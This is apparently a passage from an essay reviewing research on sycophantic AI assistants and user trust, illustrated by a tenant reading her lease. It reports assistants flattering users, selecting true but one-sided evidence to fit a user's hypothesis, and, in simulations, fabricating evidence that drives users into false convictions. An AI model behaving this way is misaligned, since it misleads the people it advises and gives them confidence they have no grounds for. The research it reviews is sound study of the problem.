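People make a similar mistake with groups of advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung cite Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) for the finding that people often ignore whether opinions depend on one another and rely heavily on the agreement among them. A tenant who tells three assistants what she believes and asks each for its view may count their agreement as three confirmations and feel correspondingly sure, even if all three are only repeating her own opinion.

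### Judging the claim and the adviser together

The judge in these experiments could assess each adviser over many questions, but the tenant had only one answer from each assistant and had to decide at the same time how far to believe it and how far to trust its source. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) distinguishes two ways to assess a source. In outcome-based updating, a person compares the source's past reports with what turned out to be true, and in expectation-based updating, she compares them with what she already believes. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compared such strategies in simulations and measured the harm from misjudging how good one's evidence is.

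The simplest model of expectation-based updating comes from the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann. A source is either fully reliable and always tells the truth, or unreliable and answers at random. Let *h* be the tenant's confidence in her reading of the lease and *r* her initial probability that the assistant is reliable. If an unreliable assistant is equally likely to agree or disagree, then by Bayes' rule

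P(reliable | agrees) = *hr* / (*hr* + ½(1 − *r*)).

Suppose a tenant is 70% confident in her reading of her lease and gives an assistant a 50% chance of being reliable. If the assistant agrees with her, its chance of being reliable rises to 58% in her estimate, and her confidence in her reading rises to 88%. If it disagrees, those figures fall to 37.5% and 44%. So if her reading is wrong, a perfectly rational tenant with these starting beliefs would trust an assistant that misread the lease more than one that read it correctly.

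Disagreement lowers trust in the assistant by 12.5 points, while agreement raises it by only 8. The tenant expected agreement, so she learns less from it. There are hints of the same pattern in some experiments on AI assistants, where people seem to penalise disagreement more than they reward agreement. Even a person without any pride could show this pattern, so wounded pride isn't needed to explain it.

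The result depends on how an unreliable source is assumed to behave. Suppose the tenant thinks that an assistant is either reliable or a flatterer that always agrees, and she expects a reliable assistant to agree with probability 0.7. Agreement then *lowers* her probability that the assistant is reliable from 50% to 41%, while disagreement would prove it reliable. Trusting those who agree is therefore reasonable when the main risk is an incompetent adviser, but not when the main risk is a flatterer.

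Real people seem to reason roughly as the Bovens and Hartmann model describes. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) studied how a source affects people's view of its message and how the message affects their view of the source. Merdes and colleagues take the results as evidence that lay people use expectations to judge reliability. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also found support for the model in an experiment where some sources were independent and others shared a background.

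Merdes and colleagues compared the Bovens and Hartmann model with one by Olsson, which also allows for sources that are systematically wrong. They argue that neither solves the bootstrapping problem, in which the tenant uses her belief to decide whether to trust the assistant and then uses the assistant to strengthen that belief.

Someone who does this one answer at a time can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the tenant asks the assistant from the Bovens and Hartmann example two separate questions about the clause, and both answers support her reading. Her confidence should be 92% if she considers them together, but she reaches 96% if she updates after the first and then treats her new belief and new trust as unrelated. Merdes and colleagues point out that people can hardly avoid working this way, since the correct calculation requires remembering every earlier report and starting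 again from the beginning.

### Sources that learn what the audience expects

A source that knows how people judge it can exploit that knowledge, and *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) applies this idea to the news. Readers who can't check a story tend to think better of an outlet whose reports fit what they already believe, so an outlet that wants a reputation for quality has a reason to slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs. This slant can leave everyone in the market worse off, including the readers. The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence of the truth. Developers who train assistants on users' ratings may create a similar incentive. If so, we should expect the most sycophancy on questions where users never find out the answer.

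Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show that even a small bias in the reader can do a lot of damage. Each person in their model follows a long series of political issues, such as whether masks prevent disease. She has some rough reasoning of her own about each, and judges a source by how closely its reports track that reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is noisy but wrongly assumes that it is unbiased. After enough issues, her trust in a source settles at

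trust = source's accuracy + (her bias × source's bias) / her accuracy.

Accuracy here means correlation with the truth, and bias means correlation with one side's political position. The problem arises when a person estimates a source's accuracy by dividing its correlation with her own reasoning by her own accuracy. Noisy reasoning correlates only weakly even with a perfect source, so someone who knows her reasoning is noisy will take a weak correlation as a strong sign of quality.

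Suppose her accuracy is 0.2 and her bias only 0.1. Her trust in a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 is 0.6, as it should be. Her trust in a source biased in the same direction as she is, with an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7, is 0.3 + (0.1 × 0.7)/0.2 = 0.65. She trusts the biased source more, although it is half as accurate. If her own accuracy were 0.5, her trust in the biased source would be only 0.44, and she would correctly trust the neutral source more.

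The first premise holds in this model because her reasoning does point towards the truth, but the second fails because her errors and the source's lean the same way. Reading more widely may not help her, since she judges every new source by the same biased reasoning. A sycophantic assistant can slant its answers towards each user's views at once, whereas a news outlet's slant at least puts off readers on the other side.

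### Evidence chosen to fit the user

An assistant can also mislead a user through the evidence it gives her, without stating a verdict. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) examines a user who reasons perfectly but assumes that the examples she receives come from the world at large, when the assistant actually picks them to fit the hypothesis she has just stated.

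Let *p*(*h*) be the probability she gives to each hypothesis *h*. She states one of them, *h*\*, choosing each as often as she thinks it likely. The assistant then draws an example *d* from those that *h*\* would produce. Averaged over everything she might state and every example she might receive, her updated belief in each hypothesis is the same as before:

E[*p*(*h* | *d*)] = *p*(*h*).

When an AI system's examples turn up exactly as often as a user's own beliefs predict, they can't, on average, correct those beliefs. A large group of such users would learn nothing. But an individual who keeps seeing examples that fit one hypothesis will grow steadily more confident in it, whether or not it is true.

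Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds they stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another set of numbers from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might then see 8-10-12. The chatbot has told her nothing false, because that set obeys the true rule, but the set also fits her narrower guess. A set such as 2-8-14 would have shown her that the guess was wrong.

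| How the chatbot chose its numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the chatbot without special instructions did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. Those who saw random sets were five times as likely to find the rule as those who used the uninstructed chatbot. Most people who saw random sets still failed, but their confidence fell sharply. They also dropped out more often (16% gave no final confidence rating, against 2% of those who saw confirming sets), which may have distorted the results for that group somewhat. The difference in success between confirming and contradicting sets could be due to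 chance.

In a fifth condition, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which numbers to choose. In this condition, 11.8% of participants found the rule, no worse than with the uninstructed chatbot. The choice of examples seems to have done more harm than the praise, and it is harder to notice. The experiment measured people's confidence in their guesses, not their trust in the chatbot, but it bears on trust because a user who feels she is making progress has an apparent reason to think well of whatever is helping her.

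The second premise fails here even though the chatbot's numbers are correct and it doesn't have to tell the user that she is right. Her hypothesis determines which correct examples she sees, so they provide no independent check on it.

### Whether it helps to know about sycophancy

The obvious remedy is to tell users that assistants flatter them. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen if the users then reasoned perfectly. They were studying what they call delusional spiralling, where people come out of long chatbot conversations convinced of outlandish things.

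The simulated user must decide between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out 50% confident in each. In every round she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot has two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, making up evidence if necessary. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

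This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that made up evidence at random did less harm at every level, so fabrication alone doesn't explain the result. The sycophantic chatbot strengthens a user's opinion, the user becomes more likely to voice it, and the chatbot strengthens it again.

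Chandra and colleagues then barred the chatbot from making things up. It could still choose which of two true items to mention, so false convictions became less common but did not disappear. When the user voices the false opinion, at least one of the two items will support it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and a fully sycophantic chatbot will report that one. An impartial chatbot would give her support for the false opinion only 40% of the time. Each supporting item multiplies her odds by 1.5, so her confidence in the false claim rises from 50% to 99% once she has seen twelve more items for it than against it.

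So far the user has assumed the chatbot is impartial, and her initial opinion is no better than a coin toss, so neither premise holds. The researchers next gave her a full understanding of how a sycophantic chatbot behaves, so that she was uncertain only about how often this one behaved that way. She then estimated how sycophantic it was and whether the claim was true at the same time.

This helped a great deal. On average, users' estimates followed the chatbot's real rate of sycophancy, and they discounted its replies accordingly. If the chatbot was very sycophantic, they soon noticed, and their belief in the claim stayed near 50%. But when it could invent evidence and between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic, users still became convinced of the false claim significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. The informed user no longer assumes that the second premise holds,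 but she can't always tell how badly it fails. She can detect a chatbot that flatters her all the time because it agrees too much, like the echo in the dots example, but one that flatters her only occasionally looks much like an honest chatbot that happens to agree.

A sycophantic chatbot that reported only true items misled this informed user more often than one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths leave less statistical evidence of sycophancy than inventions do. They compare this chatbot to assistants that retrieve documents and cite their sources but are still trained on users' approval. Retrieval and citation may therefore make sycophancy harder for a careful user to detect, though they reduce the harm to a trusting one.

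The simulated user is in a worse position than most people because she hears about the world only from the chatbot. The tenant, for example, has her lease to check. An assistant could support her interpretation by accurately quoting a clause about tenants who leave early while omitting the one about renewal. She would find the omission only by reading the rest of the lease herself.

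## The case that users discount flattery and still gain from the advice

Letters of recommendation are nearly always favourable, but employers still learn from them by discounting the praise and looking at what the candidate did and what the letter leaves out. People may read an agreeable AI assistant's advice in much the same way.

On this view, agreeing with users earns trust only up to a point, because they come to expect it or find it suspicious. Agreeable advice can also be informative enough to improve a decision. Either claim could be true without the other, since an assistant that flatters users could help them even after losing their trust, or keep their trust without telling them anything useful. If both are true, people may trust ordinary assistants mostly because the advice is useful.

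### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

The best evidence that agreeable advice can help comes from an experiment that the economists Conlon and Schwardmann ran with 1,510 people in the United States in March 2026. They gave each participant ten of 30 decision tasks, all taken from earlier research so that nobody could accuse them of picking tasks to suit a conclusion. Seven of the tasks, such as working out a taxpayer's bill, had a correct answer. The researchers treated the rest as subjective, such as splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or deciding how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Most of the tasks could affect participants' pay.

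Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards keeping more of the money in savings or putting more of it into the fund. Each participant then decided some tasks without an assistant, some after chatting with a baseline assistant, and some after chatting with a more sycophantic one. The chats lasted two and a half to four minutes, and the opening message, which participants could edit, included their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann designed the baseline assistant to resemble ChatGPT. The sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help users feel confident in their leaning.

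Even the baseline assistant tended to argue for the user's leaning. The researchers listed 201 arguments that bore on the decisions and used another AI model to record which ones came up in each conversation. On average, 62% of the baseline assistant's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic assistant.

If people took this one-sidedness at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann call this distance polarisation and measure it as the average choice of people who leaned one way minus the average choice of those who leaned the other. Suppose that, without a chat, cautious people put an average of $300 of their $1,000 into the fund and bolder people put in $700, a gap of $400. If a chat moves the averages to $350 and $650, polarisation falls to $300. To combine the tasks, the researchers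 divided each gap by the standard deviation of choices among people who had no chat.

The gap between the two groups averaged 1.03 standard deviations without a chat. It was 0.81 after a chat with the baseline assistant, and the two groups had moved towards each other by about the same amount. After a chat with the more sycophantic assistant, the gap was 1.00, which was not significantly different from the gap without a chat.

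The baseline assistant narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was statistically significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. It seemed to push people apart in only one task, where they stated what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Part of the average fall in the gap may come from three tasks with only two options, where someone already at one extreme can move only towards the other. When the researchers replaced those choices with ratings of certainty, the fall was 0.13 and still significant.

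Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields and asked them to forecast the results. About 85% correctly predicted that the baseline assistant would be sycophantic, but 82% thought that chatting with a sycophantic assistant would increase polarisation. Most of those who predicted a decrease thought more flattery would backfire and reduce polarisation further, but it cancelled the reduction. Only six of the 249 correctly predicted both that the assistant would reduce polarisation and that its sycophancy would work against this.

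### How a sycophantic assistant can inform

One of the tasks shows how an assistant can be agreeable and useful in the same reply. Each of three players had $3 and could pay any part of it into a shared fund, which would grow by a fifth and then be split equally among them. One participant was leaning towards paying in very little. The baseline assistant agreed that holding back was tempting, but said all three would end up with less if everyone did it. It also calculated that each dollar paid in would return only 40 cents to the person who paid it. The participant contributed $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning contributed nothing after talking to the more sycophantic assistant, which praised the participant's instincts and past experience and offered no such calculation.

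These two people may have differed to begin with, but their conversations illustrate the explanation Conlon and Schwardmann favour. Someone who leans one way has probably thought less about the arguments on the other side, so hearing one may move her more than two further arguments for what she already thinks. A little flattery may also make her more willing to listen, or she may discount it, as a buyer discounts an advertisement.

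The researchers found little support for the idea that polarisation fell simply because people who chat spend longer thinking. It fell no further in tasks where people took longer. It did depend on what the assistants said, and the one-sidedness of their arguments was a stronger predictor than their flattery.

### Accuracy and certainty

Polarisation can fall even as decisions get worse. Suppose a taxpayer owes $10,000. Those who lean low estimate $10,000 on average, and those who lean high estimate $14,000. If an assistant persuades both groups to say $13,000, it removes the polarisation but raises the average error from $2,000 to $3,000. When a question has no correct answer, it is even harder to say whether people who move towards one another have chosen better, because a cautious saver, for example, may have had good reasons for her caution.

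The seven objective tasks are therefore the strongest evidence that the advice helped. The table gives each assistant's effect compared with having no chat, in standard deviations. Certainty is how likely participants thought it was that their choice was the right one for them. Where two figures appear, the second is adjusted for differences between tasks and between people.

| | Baseline assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
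|---|---|---|
| Error, objective tasks | −0.12, −0.12 | −0.10, −0.04 |
| Certainty, objective tasks | +0.16, +0.14 | +0.17, +0.17 |
| Certainty, subjective tasks | +0.13, +0.12 | +0.20, +0.19 |

The baseline assistant made people modestly more accurate. The more sycophantic assistant probably helped less, although the difference was not statistically reliable. In the adjusted analysis, the sycophantic assistant's benefit could be due to chance. But it made people at least as certain of their answers as the baseline did, and significantly more certain on the subjective tasks.

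Conlon and Schwardmann take the rise in certainty as a sign that people learned something from the baseline assistant. They may be right, but certainty is a poor guide to how much people learned. The more sycophantic assistant raised certainty more even though it offered a narrower selection of arguments, so users who judged the two assistants by how sure they felt afterwards would have wrongly preferred it.

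The experiment also compares the baseline assistant with no assistant, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to ask ChatGPT or nobody. The baseline assistant did better. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a less agreeable assistant, but it might have done better still, since adding sycophancy reduced the benefit. In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, people did worse with an uninstructed chatbot than with unbiased examples, but no group worked alone. The two results are compatible, because an agreeable assistant could easily be better than nothing and worse than a candid one.

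It is also doubtful that users discounted the flattery. The more sycophantic assistant added 0.12 standard deviations to the gap between the two groups in how sure they were that their side was right. Someone who knew that an assistant would support her whichever way she leaned should not take its support as evidence that she was right. People who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI also responded no differently from those who didn't. Polarisation did fall more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less (0.26 against 0.10), perhaps because they had learned how to interpret its answers, though frequent users may differ in other ways. The simplest explanation for the benefit is that more than a third of the baseline assistant's arguments went against the user's leaning, and people can gain from those arguments without discounting any flattery.

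### Little demand for more agreement

After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been on a five-point scale. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and the researchers acted on this choice for one participant in a hundred. Participants rated the more sycophantic assistant slightly lower than the baseline, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although this last difference could be due to chance.

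These differences are tiny. Participants didn't know which model they were using, but they preferred OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to its older GPT-4o by 0.18 points for usefulness and about 5 percentage points for reuse, so whatever made the newer model better mattered more to them than the extra agreement did.

Conlon and Schwardmann didn't ask about trust, but their results fit those of Naveed and Fain, who found that openly sycophantic versions won no more trust than the baseline.

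The baseline assistant was typical of what people use. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About two thirds were less sycophantic than the baseline, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. The models had not become clearly more sycophantic since 2024. The researchers suggest that companies may already make their models agree about as much as users like.

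If so, competition for users may not make assistants much more sycophantic. But that isn't evidence that the current level of sycophancy is good for anyone, since it may just be the level beyond which more agreement wins no more approval.

### When agreement looks insincere

Sun and Wang found that whether agreement seems sincere depends on how the assistant expresses it. They asked 224 people to discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. The chatbot always began with a balanced overview and asked for the user's opinion. It then took the side of half the participants, stressing the benefits to supporters and the risks to sceptics, and continued to give the other half both sides. Within each half, it praised some users warmly and was neutral and professional with the rest.

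Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale. Agreeing with the statement that it was pretending something to please its users, for example, lowered its rating.

| | Praised the user | Neutral manner |
|---|---|---|
| **Took the user's side** | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| **Kept giving both sides** | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with people made the chatbot seem less authentic when it praised them but more authentic when it was neutral. On average, agreement made almost no difference, so an experiment that varied only agreement could have missed both effects.

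Sun and Wang conclude that agreement with praise lowers trust and that agreement without praise raises it. Their evidence for this is less direct than their evidence about authenticity, because they didn't report a significant difference in trust between the four versions of the chatbot. Instead, they estimated how much the versions differed in authenticity and how closely authenticity was correlated with trust, then combined the two estimates. This assumes that people trusted the chatbot because it seemed authentic, not the other way round.

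People felt less irritated and argumentative when the chatbot agreed with them, and those who felt this way trusted its competence more. Praise made the conversation feel more like one with a person, which was also associated with more trust. A flattering, agreeable chatbot may therefore gain trust in some ways while losing it in others.

Participants' written comments afterwards support the main result. Groups averaged 56 people, and 26 of those who got both praise and agreement were sceptical. One of them compared the chatbot to a "yes man". The neutral version that took people's side drew less suspicion. One participant noticed that it agreed with him, but put this down to the quality of his argument: "I think I was making good points".

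He may have been right, but the chatbot would have agreed with him anyway, so users' dislike of flattery is only limited reassurance. Praise seems to alert people to agreement that they would otherwise take as a compliment to their reasoning. A developer who removed the praise but kept the agreement could end up with an assistant that people trust more but have less reason to trust. In an exploratory analysis, Sun and Wang found that people most often kept or strengthened their original view after using the neutral chatbot that agreed with them (73%, against 57% for the neutral one that gave both sides). The size of the average change in attitude did not follow the same pattern, so this result is only suggestive.

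### An assistant that agreed with everything

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), an early experiment, tested a much cruder form of flattery. One hundred people each gave a first and then a final answer to three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Between the two answers, they had to consult an assistant on the first question and could choose whether to do so on the other two. Half used the standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said.

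With the standard version, 47 of 50 people used the assistant and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 with the sycophantic version. Carro calls this demonstrated trust, but other researchers call it reliance. Of the 29, sixteen never learned the correct answers, and fifteen of those sixteen still said afterwards that the assistant's answers were unreliable or inaccurate. Twelve gave its habit of agreeing as the reason. Following an assistant that has just repeated your own guess doesn't require you to change your answer, so their reliance is weak evidence of whether they believed it.

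Carro also compared people's trust in language models before and after the task. Trust rose among those who used the standard ChatGPT and fell among those who used the sycophantic version. The fall was significant only for people who had seen the correct answers (*p* = 0.0016, compared with 0.26 for those who hadn't). Carro concludes that sycophancy reduces trust whether or not users can check the answers. The comments support this but the ratings don't, at least with groups of about 25.

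The distrust Carro found may also not extend to a subtler assistant. Carro excluded 70 further participants, some because the sycophantic version had given an accurate answer instead of agreeing, so those who remained had mostly seen the assistant at its worst. Carro acknowledges that the agreement was also highly exaggerated. Many participants recognised that something was odd and blamed the special version or the prompt they had been told to type, and 38% said they would keep using language models under other conditions, such as with the ordinary ChatGPT.

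### What users notice

Outside experiments, some users are very good at spotting sycophancy. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The most obvious sign to these users was stock praise at the start of an answer. Some also tested for sycophancy by proposing a business idea they knew to be bad, presenting their own writing as somebody else's, putting the same question to another model, or asking a question twice with a different slant to see whether the answer changed.

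One user's remedy was to ask about the benefits and drawbacks of a food without mentioning that it might have made them ill. Others gave ChatGPT standing instructions to challenge them, switched to a different assistant, or skipped past the compliments to the content.

These are real examples of people discounting flattery, but the researchers found them by searching for words connected with sycophancy, so most of the people in the sample had already noticed it. The data can't show how many users never notice. Some people who noticed it also didn't mind it. By a rough keyword count, about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour, about the same share as expressed concern. Only 1.3% mentioned a problem with trust.

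Compliments are also easier to discount than agreement. The tenant could ignore the first assistant's praise for her careful reading and still believe that she didn't need to give notice. To discount the agreement, she would have to suspect that the assistant had adjusted its reading of the clause to match hers.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested whether people notice a chatbot's agreement when its tone doesn't reveal it. They asked 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning to fix faulty programs with the help of two equally pleasant chatbots. One confirmed users' mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and the other corrected them. Measured by the programs' performance, students on average fixed about half of the problem with the chatbot that corrected them and almost none of it with the one that agreed. Yet they rated the two about equally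 helpful and reliable. When asked afterwards whether the chatbots had differed, 12 students saw no difference, five mentioned something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and only seven described anything like agreeableness.

About half of the students said they had seen ordinary chatbots contradict themselves to agree with users. One said that agreement made them sceptical of an answer and that they would rather the chatbot were rude. The same student did worse with the agreeing chatbot and blamed their own badly informed questions. Knowing that chatbots flatter people had not helped this student recognise the flattery at the time.

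People are much better at noticing sycophancy when a researcher draws their attention to it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants answered questions about how sycophantic a chatbot was, and rated highly sycophantic ones more than two standard deviations above the others. In two of its studies, people who found a chatbot obsequious tended to trust it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), but their trust had almost no relation to how uncritically they thought it agreed with them. So even when users notice that an assistant agrees with them uncritically, they may hold this against it less than they would fawning.

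### Why the findings on trust conflict

Experiments have variously found that people trust a more agreeable assistant more, less, or about the same. The experiments compared different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

| | The more agreeable assistant was compared with | Task | Result for the more agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One that criticised the user | Personal quarrels | More trust |
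| Naveed and Fain | An uninstructed baseline | Policy discussions | No detectable difference in trust |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | A baseline resembling ChatGPT | Decisions, mostly for money | Slightly lower ratings |
| Sun and Wang | One that gave both sides | Self-driving cars | More authentic if neutral, less if it praised |
| Carro | The standard ChatGPT | Factual questions | Less reliance, and a fall in trust |
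| Bo and colleagues | One that corrected mistakes | Fixing programs | No significant difference in rated reliability |

The choice of comparison assistant probably best explains why the results differ. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable assistant with one that opposed the user, whereas Naveed and Fain, and Conlon and Schwardmann, compared an already agreeable assistant with a more agreeable one. Trust may rise steeply as an assistant goes from contradicting people to agreeing with them about as often as ChatGPT does, and then level off. If so, Cheng and colleagues found a gain in trust and the other two experiments did not because they tested different parts of the same curve.

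Trust may then fall once the agreement becomes blatant, as it did in Carro's experiment. How soon that happens seems to depend on the accompanying praise as well as the agreement itself, which would explain why Sun and Wang's chatbot seemed insincere only when it both praised people and took their side. However, participants rated the praising version only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral one on a seven-point scale, even though Sun and Wang deliberately exaggerated the difference in manner. If participants hardly noticed the praise, it is a little surprising that it changed how they saw the agreement.

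The task matters too. If someone describes a quarrel and asks whether she behaved well, an endorsement can satisfy her even if it is mistaken. But if she asks when Napoleon died, an assistant that accepts any month she suggests is no use to her. Paying people for correct answers should make them care more about whether advice is right and less about whether it is pleasant. Whether the question is a moral one probably doesn't explain the difference, since the effect of Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline assistant on polarisation didn't differ significantly between moral and other tasks. Those tasks involved strangers and small sums, though, and nobody had to defend something they had done. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm where a person's identity or self-image is at stake.

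The results of Bo and colleagues are harder to explain with a single relationship between agreement and trust, because students rated the chatbot that corrected them as reliable as the one that agreed with them. Perhaps this was because the chatbot corrected them in a friendly way, or because they had no settled opinion to defend. The study had 24 participants, so it could also have missed a moderate difference. Still, it gives some reason to hope that an assistant can correct people without losing their trust.

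No experiment has yet varied agreement over its whole range on the same task while holding praise constant, so the curve is a guess that fits the results. It also describes only first impressions, because the conversations in these studies lasted minutes. Over months of use, people might tire of agreement or come to depend on it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which included a three-week study, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that most people who could choose between styles of assistant preferred the sycophantic one. They preferred it because it made them feel understood rather than because they thought its advice was better.

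## The case that agreement and support are benefits in themselves

Suppose the tenant has to choose between a central but noisy flat and a quiet one a long way from her work. Unlike the question of what her lease means, this choice has no answer that is correct for everyone, because the better flat depends on how much the tenant minds noise. An adviser who minds noise as much as she does will usually give her better advice than one who doesn't.

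In cases like this, an assistant that fits its advice to the user may deserve the trust it gains. Defenders of agreeable assistants can also argue that encouragement helps people listen to advice and act on it, and that feeling understood is good in itself.

### Advice that depends on values

Suppose the tenant gives the central flat 3 out of 10 for quiet and 9 for its commute, and gives the outlying flat 9 and 4. If *w* is the weight she puts on quiet, each flat is worth

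*w* × quiet + (1 − *w*) × commute.

With *w* = 0.7, the central flat scores 4.8 and the outlying one 7.5. An adviser who knew both flats equally well but gave quiet a weight of 0.3 would score them 7.2 and 5.5 and recommend the flat she would like less. An adviser's reliability for this task depends partly on sharing her weights, so trust based on those shared weights can be warranted.

Shared values are especially useful when the adviser has no track record. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) gives the example of an architect. If you and the architect both value beauty, you can trust the architect to design something beautiful. Similarly, in the four studies of musical choices in *Receiving advice on matters of taste*, people with discriminating taste tended to seek the opinion of someone similar to them rather than that of the majority.

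This argument supports matching a user's values, which can mean disagreeing with her conclusion. If the tenant were leaning towards the central flat because she had visited it on a quiet Sunday, an assistant that shared her priorities should talk her out of it.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the values an AI adviser appeals to from the option it recommends. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option but argued from the competing value. The third argued from the participant's values for the opposite option. For example, it recommended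 preparing for the presentation to someone who put kindness above achievement, on the grounds that caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision, 40% of the time they picked the one that used their values to argue against the option they seemed to favour. They picked the one that matched their values and supported that option 31% of the time, and the one that only supported the option 29% of the time. So people don't always want an adviser to confirm the option they seem to favour. However, the researchers inferred this option from the questionnaire and didn't ask participants what they would do, so some may have picked the opposing adviser because they agreed with it.

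That adviser also lost its lead when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what they would say, so sharing someone's values evidently isn't enough to win every kind of trust. Participants could also refuse all three advisers, and they did so 12% of the time when they would only be consulting the adviser and 38% of the time when it would act for them.

*More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) measured trust in artificial advisers more directly. In the study, 89 people planned a hostage rescue with five artificial agents designed to share each participant's values to different degrees. Participants rated the agent meant to be the second-closest match as more similar to them than the one meant to be the closest, so the researchers used participants' own ratings of similarity instead. People trusted an agent more when they saw it as sharing their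 values (a rank correlation of 0.46). Similarity may create trust, but people may also assume that an agent they already trust is like them.

Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, varied an adviser's values and measured performance as well as trust. Students searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, the adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot protected the student's health but took extra time. One version of the adviser learned how each student weighed health against time and adopted those weights, while another kept its own.

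In an experiment with 24 students, where the adviser started with no information about their priorities, average trust was 0.65 out of 1 for the version that adapted and 0.42 for the one that didn't. The students followed the adapting version's advice at about 36 of the 40 sites, compared with 28 for the other version, and felt they had performed better with it. Their performance, scored using each student's own stated priorities, was 51.6 with the adapting version and 45.9 with the other, but this difference could be due to chance.

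This leaves it unclear whether the extra trust was warranted. Recommendations that fit a student's priorities were presumably better for that student. But students could overrule bad recommendations, so a poorly matched adviser could lose their trust without lowering their scores much. In another experiment, with 30 students, both versions started with a good estimate of typical priorities, and adapting did not increase trust.

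### When a shared value vouches for a fact

Suppose an assistant tells the tenant that it also believes renters deserve fair treatment, and that her landlord can't enforce the renewal clause. She may well share that value, but whether the landlord can enforce the clause is a question of law. In the flat example, an adviser who shares her values has the right *w* but could still be wrong about how long the train takes.

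People do let shared values influence their beliefs about facts that don't depend on those values, such as how dangerous a sweetener is. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, surveyed students in Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. Their results fitted a model in which people trust institutions that share their values, and therefore see the technology as more beneficial and less risky.

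Siegrist and Timothy Earle later distinguished between trust in an adviser's motives, which comes from shared values, and trust in its competence, which comes from its record. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested this distinction on 152 students, who estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining and travelling by car. Each student had two advisers, one more accurate than the other. A short text showed that one adviser had given the same answers as the student to five statements, such as "money matters more than most things", and the other had given the opposite answers. For the first 16 activities, students learned the true risk after making each estimate.

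Over the next 16, without that feedback, students gave more weight to the adviser who had been more accurate, as they should. They also gave more weight to the adviser who shared their values, although views on money are irrelevant to how many people die scuba diving. Neither effect detectably depended on the other.

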